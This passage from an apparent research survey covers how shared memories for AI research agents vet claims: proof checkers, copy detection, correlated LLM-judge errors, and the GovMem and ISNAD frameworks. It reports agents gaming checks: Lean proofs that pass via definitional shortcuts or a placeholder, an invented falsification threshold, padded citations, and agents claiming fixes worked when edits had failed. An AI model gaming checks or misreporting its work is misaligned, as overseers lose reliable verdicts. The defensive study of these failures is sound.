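The first complete draft described the weighted fit but gave the unweighted number, and called the hypothesis supported. Four rounds of automated review missed the mismatch before a human caught it, and the platform then changed its verdict to refuted. The advance commitment determined which number counted, but it did not reveal that the draft had used the other one. The refutation should also be worded carefully, so that other agents who reuse it don't conclude that the simulation method does not work. The weighted estimate was within 0.02% of the exact value.

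Strict record-keeping can also reject good evidence. In another project, an agent supplied evidence for 12 conditions and reported that it had met 11, but it had added a prefix to each condition's name. The platform found no matching names, so it counted no conditions as met and blocked another agent from writing the paper. The platform now gives agents the exact names before they start.

An earlier version of the platform ended a run when it failed certain checks. In 324 transcripts, Wang and colleagues found 87 cases in which an agent's work had failed a check, and only 11 later passed. Some checks were poor, such as one that required at least five citations. An agent could pass it by scattering five through the text, while a sound short paper with three would fail. The researchers stopped letting checks end runs and sent the results to a reviewer instead. The platform still refuses requests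 at a few points, such as when an agent saves a record, and each refusal must explain how the agent can proceed.

This process takes time. In one later 131-minute project, about a fifth of the time went to documenting and locking the evidence after the results were in, and nearly a quarter went to review, writing and coordination. Wang and colleagues present their projects as illustrations. They have not compared the platform with other systems or with versions that lack particular checks, so its effect on the number of false claims is unknown.

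### Proof checkers and shared libraries

Mathematics has the strictest outside check. In Lean, a proof assistant, an author writes a proof as code, and a program checks that each step follows the rules of logic. The program is small so that people can audit it. Once it accepts the proof of a lemma (a result used to prove other results), the lemma can enter a shared library. Later proofs can use the lemma without anyone rereading its proof, even if an unreliable agent wrote it.

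Admitting only checked claims largely stops errors from compounding. In an ordinary store, each premise added to an argument brings some risk that it is false. If the checker is sound and nothing is assumed beyond the library's axioms, every lemma in the library follows from those axioms, so a proof can use 25 or 25,000 lemmas without added risk.

Ordinary publication gives less protection against errors. The generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information theory, appeared in 2010, and other researchers used it widely. Thirteen years later, researchers found a gap in its proof. A new proof has since passed Lean's checks, and Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the formal version exposed further small imprecisions.

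Swarms of agents can now produce checked proofs of major results. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand of its agents had proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

Gusev and Bernal Neira ran much smaller swarms on a single machine, with subscriptions that cost $800 a month. They gave the agents a topic or field and access to papers and tools, but no scientific ideas. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result. Within a few weeks, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programs.

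Some of the main results have Lean proofs. One disproves a published conjecture in optimization, and another shows that a published analysis of a quantum algorithm fails in two places. Other results are supported by computations or reviews by agents. The researchers estimate that human review would take about 160 days, at three working days per item.

The agents had limited usage, so tokens used on a formal proof in Lean were not available for finding new results. Only some results have such proofs, so a store that admitted only formally proved results would have left out much of the work, although Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

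Wang and colleagues use a lighter check for derivations that are not in Lean. An agent proposes one step at a time, and software tests it with symbolic algebra and then with random numbers. The possible results are "verified", "numerically supported", "inconclusive" and "failed". In a derivation of the Ising model's critical temperature, the log recorded 15 results as verified, 19 as numerically supported and one as failed, which the agent then corrected. Without a separate "inconclusive" category, agents would throw out correct steps that the software could not confirm.

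### When a check confirms the wrong thing

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but the statement may not express what its author meant. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in a research swarm Paglieri and colleagues studied in 2026, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition and had no real proof. They also cite an audit in which Vamshi and Yang rejected 19 of 44 proofs from one model on one benchmark because those proofs used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result.

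The placeholder is easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption a proof depends on, but that list does not show a shortcut in a definition. Honest mistakes can also go undetected by Lean. In one formal treatment of kinetic theory, a statement held only because a class of objects it referred to contained nothing but the zero function. Lean accepted the statement, and a human reviewer found the problem.

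A misstated lemma in a shared library can mislead agents that rely on what its name or plain-language summary suggests. It does not invalidate later formal proofs, because they can use only what the lemma literally states. A faulty definition does more harm, because every theorem that uses it may mean something different from what it appears to mean.

Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that comparing a formal statement with the intended claim is far less work than checking the whole proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter. People or agents can do the comparison, and rechecking a random sample would show how often each gets it wrong. This is a good answer for a single theorem, but in a large library someone also has to check each definition the statement uses, though only once.

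The checking program may itself be faulty. The agents in Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment built software to certify lower bounds for optimization problems and first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. In a later audit, agents found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. After the agents repaired it and rechecked the old records, 188 bounds still passed. Further work raised the total to 203.

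The withdrawn bounds had invalid proofs, though none of the bounds turned out to be false. The repair was possible because the store had kept the full certificates, so the agents could run the corrected checker on every old record. If the store had kept only the word "certified" beside each bound, the agents would have had to redo the work to find out which bounds to withdraw.

Agents can also meet a requirement without serving its purpose. Wang and colleagues once required every research question to have a numerical threshold that could prove the hypothesis wrong. For a historical topic with nothing to measure, an agent invented a rule that a 30-year gap would weaken the hypothesis and a 20-year gap would refute it. The platform now requires a source for each numerical threshold and, if there is none, asks for a condition in words. Wang and colleagues concede that an unsound method can still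 pass, for example if an agent selects and validates a model on the same data.

Moving the evaluator out of the agents' control stops them from changing the score, but if they can submit without limit, they can still search for a change that scores well by luck. If an agent sent all 20 of its useless changes to the host, the chance that at least one would pass would again be 64%. The host can limit submissions or save a second set of fresh data for a final test.

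### Claims with no mechanical check

No program can settle whether a finding is important, and it is hard to write one that reliably decides whether it is new. Yin and colleagues point to an automated materials laboratory whose claims of novelty and yield later drew disputes and corrections. A program can compare a sample with a database, but a sample missing from the database may still not be new.

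One reply is to extend proof checkers to more subjects. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that researchers have written, in Lean, two theories of how gases bind to surfaces, with every assumption explicit, and are building a library for high-energy physics. A proof checker can show that a conclusion follows from a theory, but finding out whether the theory describes a real surface still takes an experiment.

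When software cannot check a conclusion, it can often check how an agent reached it. For claims based on existing records, Wang and colleagues' platform locks the search plan before the search begins. It requires the agent to report how many sources it screened, included and excluded, and to search for contrary evidence. The agent can still misread a source, but it cannot cite favorable papers without reporting how many others it found.

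Gusev and Bernal Neira would also accept some claims on agents' judgment, if experts regularly check a random sample and publish the error rate. They recommend using different companies' models as reviewers, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Each field would decide which kinds of claims need a mechanical check, which can rely on agents, and which a person must understand first. It would revisit those decisions when the models change.

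Wang and colleagues already divide the work in a similar way when a finding moves from one project to the knowledge base that all later projects share. Software alone can approve references, documented dead ends and repeat confirmations of existing entries. A person has to approve new conclusions and recommended methods, and they estimate that a research group would need to make about 5 to 15 of these decisions a week.

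## Admitting what independent sources support

Some claims have no decisive test. Suppose an agent proposes that an outage last March began when a security certificate expired. Nobody can rerun the outage, but one agent may find the expiry in the server logs, another in the hosting company's incident report, and a third in a message an engineer sent that morning. Their agreement is good evidence for the claim if none of these sources drew on the others. If all three agents instead read the same internal summary, the team has only one source.

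### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is right 70% of the time. Each independent source that supports the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. One source makes the claim 70% likely, two make it 84% likely, three 93% and five 99%. If the other sources copied the first, the probability stays at 70% however many there are.

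Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, uses the two-source case to prove that a rule based only on the reports cannot always be right. The correct answer is 84% if the sources are independent and 70% if one copied the other, but the reports look the same, so any single answer is off by at least 7 percentage points in one of these situations. A gate therefore needs provenance or some other sign of copying. Expert fact-checkers trace a repeated claim to its origin instead of counting the pages that repeat it, according to research cited in *LaunderBench* (2026).

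Bara also measured the effect with a small language model that read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. Each memo slightly distorted the true revenue. Bara combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, it did so only 26% of the time, because the range had narrowed far more than the evidence justified. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, the range contained the true revenue 93% of the time, so the number of estimates was not itself the problem.

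### AI judges and repeated reports

Many gates use a language model to weigh the evidence, and some models treat copies of a report as confirmation. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles with software that matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. They then gave four models reports containing false claims about people invented for the test, so that the models had little to go on except the reports. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when given one report and 71% when given three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, the acceptance rate rose from 21% to 90%.

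A note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to these two small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. It accepted 64% of the false claims when they came from a single report, but none when they came from three reports with the note. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person when the note was included.

A stronger model can recognize that papers share an origin and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on medical papers, where one clinical trial often produces several publications. In each of three cases, the model correctly picked out the paper from a different trial in all ten attempts. But when it weighed the evidence in a separate session, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in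 all five attempts. In each of two later cases, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none.

Grouping the evidence before the judge sees it is safer. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed the judge only the earliest report from each group of copies. Across four judges, this lowered the acceptance rate for copied falsehoods by 10 to 24 percentage points and the rate for true claims by at most about 4 points.

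Counting the groups without a judge worked badly. A rule that required two separate groups admitted 57% of the copied falsehoods. The copy detector missed 8% of lightly edited copies, and each one it missed counted as a new source. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. The detector, which compares wording, caught none of the copies that a language model had rewritten. The rule also refused every true claim that only one source had reported, which was half of the true claims in this test. This would be a problem for a team of agents, since often only one agent has looked into a question.

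### Detecting copies by their shared mistakes

Copying leaves another trace if the sources have answered many of the same questions. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for detecting copying without any provenance. The paper comes from truth discovery, the study of how to determine which of several conflicting database entries is correct.

A question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Two careful sources will often give the same true answer, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Let *ε* be the chance that a source working independently is wrong, *n* the number of possible false answers, all equally likely, and *c* the chance that a copier copies any given answer. The chances that two sources agree are then:

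| | Independent sources | One copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | (1 − *ε*)² | *c*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *ε*)² |
| Same false answer | *ε*²/*n* | *cε* + (1 − *c*)*ε*²/*n* |

Shared false answers are much stronger evidence of copying than shared true ones. Suppose each source has an error rate of 0.2, each question has 100 possible false answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. Two independent sources then share a true answer on 64% of questions, and a copier and its source do so on 77%, so each shared true answer multiplies the odds that one copies the other by only 1.2. Independent sources share a false answer on 0.04% of questions, compared with 16% for a copier and its source, so each shared false answer multiplies the odds by 400. Each question on which the two sources differ divides the odds by five.

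Finding the copiers depends on knowing which answers are false, and vice versa, so Dong and colleagues' basic algorithm, DEPEN, alternates between the two. It estimates the chance of copying for each pair of sources, discounts votes that were probably copied, picks the answer with the most votes for each question, and repeats until the answers stop changing.

### Five sources, three with one origin

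Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Source A lists all five correctly. Sources D and E copied from C, and E changed one entry.

| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
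| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A simple majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because C's mistakes have three votes each.

DEPEN gives the first source it counts a full vote. It multiplies the vote of each later source by 1 − *cP* for every source already counted that gave the same answer, where *P* is the estimated chance that one of the two copied the other. In the first round, the algorithm has not yet estimated which answers are true, so it assigns a high chance of copying to every pair that agrees often. That chance is 0.87 for A and B and 0.99 for each pair among C, D and E. For Halevy, Google gets 1.30 votes and Washington 1.24, so the algorithm already chooses the right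 answer.

In the second round, A and B share only answers that the algorithm now rates as true, so their chance of copying falls to 0.18. C, D and E share answers that it rates as false, so their chance stays at 0.97 or higher. Of these three, the first gets one vote, the second about 0.2 and the third about 0.05. Google now leads Washington by 1.85 votes to 1.25. DeWitt's case has the same pattern of votes, so the algorithm gets that one right too.

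Carey's entry is still wrong. A and B disagree, so UC Irvine and AT&T get one vote each, and BEA wins with 1.25 votes. The extra quarter of a vote comes from assuming that copiers find a fifth of their answers themselves. When Dong and colleagues also weighted sources by their estimated accuracy, the algorithm got all five entries right.

The next test applied the method to author lists from 877 online bookstores and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote was right for 71 books and DEPEN for 83. The best version, which also used sources' accuracy and the similarity between author lists, was right for 89.

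A shared store could use this method if its agents or sources make many overlapping claims with specific content. If two sources give the same wrong graduation year for Alice, that is a strong sign of copying. A shared mistake on a yes-or-no claim is much weaker evidence, because only one false answer is possible, and the same arithmetic gives a factor of about 4 instead of 400.

Copiers can also escape detection by copying only some of their answers. Dong and colleagues tested the version of the method that estimates accuracy by simulating fake sources that promoted a false answer against 25 other sources. Even 1,000 fake sources failed when they copied all their answers from one of the group, but six were enough when they copied only half and chose the rest at random.

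### Shared mistakes without copying

AI models often make the same mistake without copying each other's answers, which makes a shared mistake weaker evidence of copying. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of benchmark results and 42% on another, about double the baseline rate or more. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

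This matters for gates that ask several models to vote on a claim. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging *n* independent estimates with equally large errors divides the variance of the error by *n*. Correlated errors do not fully cancel, and the formula gives the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same error variance. The *n* votes count as *n* if *r* is 0 and as one if *r* is 1. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.44, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/*r*, or about 2.3.

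These are real figures from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families. Kohli scored each judge on 1,000 items, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then averaged the correlations between all 36 pairs of score lists. The calculation uses errors because good judges agree when they are right, even if they are independent.

| Task | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
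|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two AI responses (RewardBench) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy. When the nine actual judges all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. More elaborate ways of combining the votes helped little. The best single judge usually beat the panel, but identifying that judge requires some items with known answers.

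Some of the correlation reflects the task, because the "right" answer on MNLI is the one most of 100 people chose, and on some items people disagreed widely. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

Gusev and Bernal Neira's advice to use different companies' models as reviewers may therefore help less than it seems. In Kohli's test, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation on MNLI to 0.456. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones may not be more independent if more accurate models share more errors. In *RoPoLL* (2026), a pool of 13 judges had average correlations of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71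 on a third. Correlations that high would limit a panel of any size to about 2.0 effective votes on the first two datasets and 1.4 on the third.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each, to check whether a product's description supported a stated attribute, such as its color. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes, but no single judge did better than the panel. An expert audited 400 of the panel's verdicts and overturned none of the 100 unanimous ones and 12 of the other 300. The audit covered only verdicts that matched the label from the program that had created the example, so they had some further support. The question was also fairly easy for the judges. A team that relies on unanimous panels should measure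 how often they are wrong on its own kind of claims.

### Discounting too much

A second report from the same source can still add evidence. Two agents searching the same server logs for the cause of an outage may each notice an entry that the other missed. If they make mistakes independently, a gate that counts the logs only once discards evidence.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from a single source are worth. The table shows their results for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time.

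| Correlation between the reports | Exact value | Effective-votes formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula is exact for numerical estimates with normally distributed, equally correlated errors, as Bara shows, and slightly too generous here.

Shao and colleagues then told models to count each source only once. When reports from the same source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 test cases, and their probability estimates became less accurate. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction in those cases, but better when the reports were exact copies. So a gate should count copies once and give partial credit to separate readings of the same source. The credit should be smaller if the same model did all the reading. When one model read a memo repeatedly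 in Bara's experiment, the errors in its readings had a correlation of about 0.72, apart from any error in the memo itself.

### GovMem: grouping support before counting it

GovMem, the cautious gate that Qi and colleagues tested, applies these ideas to agents' memories. Suppose five agents report that the expired certificate caused the outage. Three read the internal summary, one copied the claim from another agent's notes on that summary, and one searched the server logs. GovMem would handle the claim in four steps:

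1. It combines the five similar observations into one candidate claim and keeps the provenance of each, including its source, the prompt behind it and the event that led to it.
2. It groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool, earlier event or intermediate result. Here it should find two groups, the summary and the logs.
3. It looks for counterevidence, such as a log entry showing that the outage began before the certificate expired. It also checks the claim's scope, so that a finding about March does not become a rule about every outage.
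4. It verifies the remaining support and admits the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

Qi and colleagues first tested this on synthetic claims, including copied, outdated and deliberately planted ones. Admitting claims by how often agents repeated them gave a store error rate (their "false promotion") of 0.597. GovMem lowered this to 0.040 while admitting 96% of the claims that belonged in the store and sending 15% of all claims to review. The test favors GovMem because Qi and colleagues built the synthetic claims around the same signals it uses.

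The results were less impressive on the 120 candidates from the project's own work. People had judged 67 of them fit to admit and 53 unfit.

| Rule | Store error rate | Fit claims admitted | Review burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count distinct sources and check scope | 0.371 | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GovMem | 0.032 | 44.8% | 69.2% |
| Review everything with correlated support | 0.033 | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.097 | 97.0% | 37.5% |

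The third rule, which is much simpler than GovMem, sends a claim to a person whenever its support is not independent and applies the first rule to the rest. GovMem admitted 30 fit claims and one unfit claim. The third rule admitted 59 fit claims and two unfit ones, with 24 fewer claims to review. On these figures the third rule is clearly better, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem does not outperform it. They suggest that GovMem may still suit teams that need structured records of why each claim was admitted.

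In a subset of 83 candidates, 46 had independent support. GovMem sent 25 of those to review, even though the risk of dependent sources did not apply to them. A rule that counts sources and checks scope would have been enough for most of them, since the claims it admitted from the independent group had an error rate of about 5%. However, every claim that the rule admitted based on a shared prompt was unfit.

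The GPT-5.5 judge admitted 65 fit claims and seven unfit ones. It needed the least review of the three stricter rules, but its errors matter more when agents combine facts. If errors are independent, there is a 60% chance that five entries it admitted are all fit, compared with 85% for the simpler rule.

These differences are based on very few errors. GovMem admitted only one unfit candidate. That candidate was one of nine it admitted from the 35 that Qi and colleagues had held back for a final test, so its store error rate on that test was 0.111, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.375.

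### Claims from outside coding agents

GovMem did worse on work from outside its own project. Its rule for counting support admitted 72 of 133 candidates from outside coding agents, but reviewers judged none of the 133 safe to admit automatically. They rejected 55 of the 72 and wanted further review of the other 17. Of all 133, they rejected 114 and left 19 for review.

Qi and colleagues had picked these candidates from a larger pool because they looked suspicious or borderline, so the result is not an error rate for ordinary claims. Many of the 72 were claims that a fix had worked when the edit had failed or the agent had only read the file. Counting sources cannot catch this kind of mistake, because independent support is useful only if each piece of evidence is about the claim.

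The two reviewers at first gave the same verdict on only 78 of the 133 candidates. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.208. Most disagreements were about whether to reject a candidate or review it further, and there was no candidate that both considered safe. The low kappa therefore casts more doubt on the split between 114 rejections and 19 reviews than on the finding that no candidate should be admitted automatically.

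The reviewers' disagreement about dependence is a bigger problem for the simpler rule, which requires all correlated support to be identified for review. They agreed on how a candidate's pieces of support depended on one another in only 56% of cases. By contrast, two researchers from Metales and colleagues' study judged 100 pairs of news articles and agreed every time on whether the articles had a common source. Copied news has matching text, but two agents that share a prompt or a tool may write quite different reports.

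The software that runs the agents could avoid some of this guesswork by recording which prompts, files and store entries each agent read before it made a claim. With such a log, a reader could see that three agents had relied on the same summary of the outage. But Bara points out that provenance cannot rule out a common origin that nobody recorded. For example, the hosting company may have based its incident report on that summary too.

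## Grading the sources and agents a claim passed through

A claim may pass through several agents before it is proposed as a fact. For example, before one agent proposes that an expired certificate caused an outage, another may have copied lines from the server logs, a second summarized them, and a third merged the summary into a page about the incident. A mistake by any of them can end up in the store, even if the logs were right. One way to decide whether to admit a claim is therefore to grade every agent that handled it and use those grades to limit how much the claim is trusted.

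### What happens to a claim on the way

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, sent claims through chains of five agents. Each agent wrote a short "verified" summary for the next, with no new evidence. In a chain of five different small models, 94% of the claims kept their meaning after the first agent, but only 31% did after the last. By then, 21% contradicted the original. The fourth model caused well over half of the damage. When one model filled all five places, an average of 63% of the claims kept their meaning.

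In a second version, agents passed on each claim with its source, evidence, history and support status. The same-model chains then kept 97% of claims intact. These agents also exchanged structured records, which may be easier to copy than prose, so provenance may explain only part of this result.

Stronger models copy facts far more reliably. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed briefs containing twelve facts through six handoffs. A strong model kept at least 97% of the facts in every message format, while a very small one kept 61% to 82%. Zeng also planted a wrong name halfway along the small model's chains, and the error survived to the end in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format.

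Zeng's agents only had to pass facts on, which is easier than editing documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models on editing work documents from 52 fields. After 20 edits, the three best models of the time had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Python code was the only field in which most models kept documents nearly intact, so an agent's record in one field may be a poor predictor of its work in another.

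Later readers may not notice the damage. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people judged text that had gone through 100 rounds of AI retelling to be more polished and credible, although it conveyed the facts less well. Later agents do not reliably repair the damage either. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found that on mathematics and science questions, agents that doubted an earlier answer still failed to correct it 53% to 94% of the time.

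### Chains of narrators

Muslim scholars faced a similar problem after Muhammad died in 632. Statements attributed to him spread from person to person, along with honest errors and forgeries. Over the following centuries, scholars came to require that each statement have an *isnād*, a list of the people who had handed it down. They compiled biographical works that graded these narrators on integrity and precision, sometimes judging the same person reliable on law but unreliable on history.

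A missing narrator lowered a chain's standing, and one weak narrator weakened the whole chain, though an independent chain could raise its standing again. Scholars also examined the text separately, because a faulty text could have a good chain. Modern historians often doubt how well this worked, since people could forge chains too. That is another reason to have a team's software, rather than its agents, record where claims came from.

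*Grading the Narrators*, by the independent researcher Ali Zahid Raja, turns these methods into a framework called ISNAD. A narrator can be a source, a tool that extracts text, a particular version of a model, or a person. Each narrator gets one of four grades per subject: reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. A new version of a model starts ungraded because the previous version's record may not apply to it.

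A chain takes the grade of its weakest narrator, and if the record has a gap, the chain can be graded no higher than weak. Raja makes a partial exception for models that write new text, since they may have the information needed to correct an earlier mistake. Such a model can raise a claim's grade no higher than its own, and only if other evidence supports the correction. A tool that only extracts or shortens text cannot raise a claim's grade.

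A separate chain with no narrators in common can also raise a claim's grade, within a limit, but several weak chains cannot vouch for one another. A content check then compares the claim with what the store already holds. The two results together decide what happens:

| Chain | Content agrees with the store | Content contradicts the store | Content cannot be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: complete, all narrators reliable | Serve | Send to a person | Serve with a caveat |
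| Good: complete, but a narrator is ungraded or middling | Serve with a caveat and seek corroboration | Hold for review | Hold for review |
| Weak: a weak narrator or a gap | Hold until another chain supports it | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| Includes a rejected narrator | Reject, and quarantine the narrator | Reject, and quarantine the narrator | Reject, and quarantine the narrator |

"Serving" a claim means letting others use it as a fact. Raja considers a claim that comes through a sound chain but contradicts the store the most valuable case for a person to review, because either the new claim or something already in the store needs attention.

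### One claim through three links

Suppose a store takes in a physics textbook that gives a photon's momentum as *p* = *h*/*λ*, Planck's constant divided by the wavelength. A program extracts the claim from a PDF of the textbook, and a model then writes it up for the store. The textbook and the program are both graded "reliable", but the model is a new version with no grade, so the chain is "good" rather than "sound".

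The store already contains the formula *p* = *mv*, momentum equals mass times velocity. The content check reports a contradiction, so the claim waits for review. A person sees that both formulas are right, one for light and one for ordinary slow-moving objects, and adds those conditions to both entries. In Raja's trial with real textbooks, all 19 contradictions the system found were of this kind. Without review, a store might have replaced one true statement with another.

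### The weakest link or the product

If reliabilities are numbers, a gate could multiply them instead of taking the lowest. Suppose the textbook and the program each pass on a claim correctly 99% of the time, and the model 85% of the time. The weakest-link rule gives 85%. If errors are independent, the chance that all three links are correct is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85, or 83%. The two results are close because the model causes most of the errors.

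The weakest-link rule and the product of the reliabilities differ greatly for a long chain of fairly good links. With ten links that are each 95% reliable, the weakest-link rule gives 95%, but the product is about 60%. The lowest reliability is an upper limit on the chance that every link is correct, and that chance reaches the limit only if the links' errors all fall on the same claims.

Laban and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. They had models complete ten round trips, each an edit followed by its reversal, and scored how closely the document still matched the original. The product forecast below assumes that each round trip did as much damage as the first.

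| Model | After one round trip (weakest-link forecast) | Product forecast after ten | Actual score after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |

The actual similarity scores fall between the two forecasts. The scores are not probabilities, but they suggest that the weakest-link rule is too generous when a claim passes through many similar steps. Raja acknowledges part of this problem. If a claim goes through the same lossy tool twice, its grade should fall further, but the software does not yet do this.

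Raja still prefers grades to numbers, because a figure such as 0.87 looks more precise than the evidence behind it. This preference is reasonable for short chains. For longer ones, a gate could lower the grade after a set number of steps, which doesn't require exact probabilities.

### The test on 20,000 textbook claims

Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, using software to damage some of them, for example by swapping digits or dropping a "not". The four narrators were two text extractors, which damaged 1% and 18% of claims, and two models, which damaged 2% and 15%. The system used 30% of the claims to grade the narrators and the other 14,001 to test the gate.

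The software correctly gave high grades to the two careful narrators and rejected the model with the 15% fault rate in almost every trial. It then quarantined all 4,057 claims from chains with a rejected narrator, which confirms that it follows its rule. But the rule also quarantines many undamaged claims. Even if all 4,057 had also come through the worse extractor, about 70% of them would have been undamaged (0.85 × 0.82).

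The system never graded the worst narrator, the extractor with the 18% fault rate. Raja says this happened because too few of its claims appeared in each subject during calibration. This is puzzling because the paper also describes a random assignment with equal chances, which should have given that extractor about half the claims. The system treated the missing grade as middling, so the extractor's chains could still rank as good. A later version of the software rates a chain with an ungraded narrator as weak.

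The gate served at most 4.8% of the claims, even when reviewers had time for half of them. None of the served claims had damage, probably in part because the simulated reviewer never made a mistake. The main obstacle was the content check, which compared words and was inconclusive on most real prose. Under the decision table, a claim with a good chain but unverifiable content has to wait for a person. In a separate test, a looser rule for downgrading narrators raised the share served to 10%, but the system then did not identify the true grade of any of the four narrators.

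Two analyses were inconclusive. Raja had planned to compare ISNAD's gate with one that relied on a model's stated confidence, with both serving the same share of claims. Matching the shares matters because a gate can easily avoid errors by serving almost nothing. The confidence gate served 20% of claims with an error rate of 15%, but ISNAD never served that large a share. The confidence scores were also artificial and unrelated to the damage, so the test could not show whether a real model's confidence is useful.

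Raja tested corroboration separately, on 603 pairs of matching statements from two editions of Wikipedia and 104 pairs from physics textbooks. The system upgraded the claim every time, and on Wikipedia it also refused all eight upgrades it should have refused. But the weak chains counted as weak only because Raja had labeled them that way, and the tests did not measure whether upgraded claims were more often true. Such matches are also rare in technical writing. ISNAD's *Isnād–Rijāl Framework*, the notes for an earlier release, reports 5 matches in the 20,000 textbook claims.

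The content check is still the main constraint in version 3.2 of ISNAD, released in October 2026. With the simple offline check, the gate serves no claims. A language-model check can clear claims, but it labeled 39.1% of deliberately corrupted claims as consistent with the store.

### Limiting how far a weak source can move a belief

A gate can also let every report change a stored belief, but by an amount that depends on its source. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested this with a memory called Nous. For each question, such as which database a project uses, Nous stores a probability for every possible answer. When a report names one of *n* possible answers, Nous updates each probability like this:

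new probability ∝ old probability × *r*, for the answer in the report

new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1), for each other answer

It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The reliability *r* is the lower of two scores, one for the trustworthiness of the source and one for how confident the wording sounds:

*r* = min(source trust, confidence of the wording)

Confident wording therefore cannot raise a report's reliability above the limit for its source. The limit matters because anyone can write confidently. When Singh scored reliability from wording alone, a planted falsehood beginning "Confirmed" received 0.96.

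With two possible answers, a report with reliability *r* multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by *r*/(1 − *r*). If the answers start out equally likely and four reports with a reliability of 0.9 support PostgreSQL, the odds in its favor become 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Each report for MongoDB with a reliability of 0.6 multiplies MongoDB's odds by 1.5, so 22 of them are enough to make it the more likely answer. Reports with a reliability of 0.5 have no effect, however many arrive, and each report below 0.5 makes its own answer less likely.

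In Singh's simulations, an attacker sent up to 50 false reports against four trusted ones. A memory that kept the latest report always ended up with the false answer, and so did a memory that followed the majority once the attacker had sent ten reports. Nous never ended up with the false answer when source trust was set to 0.2. This protection held up to a trust level of 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

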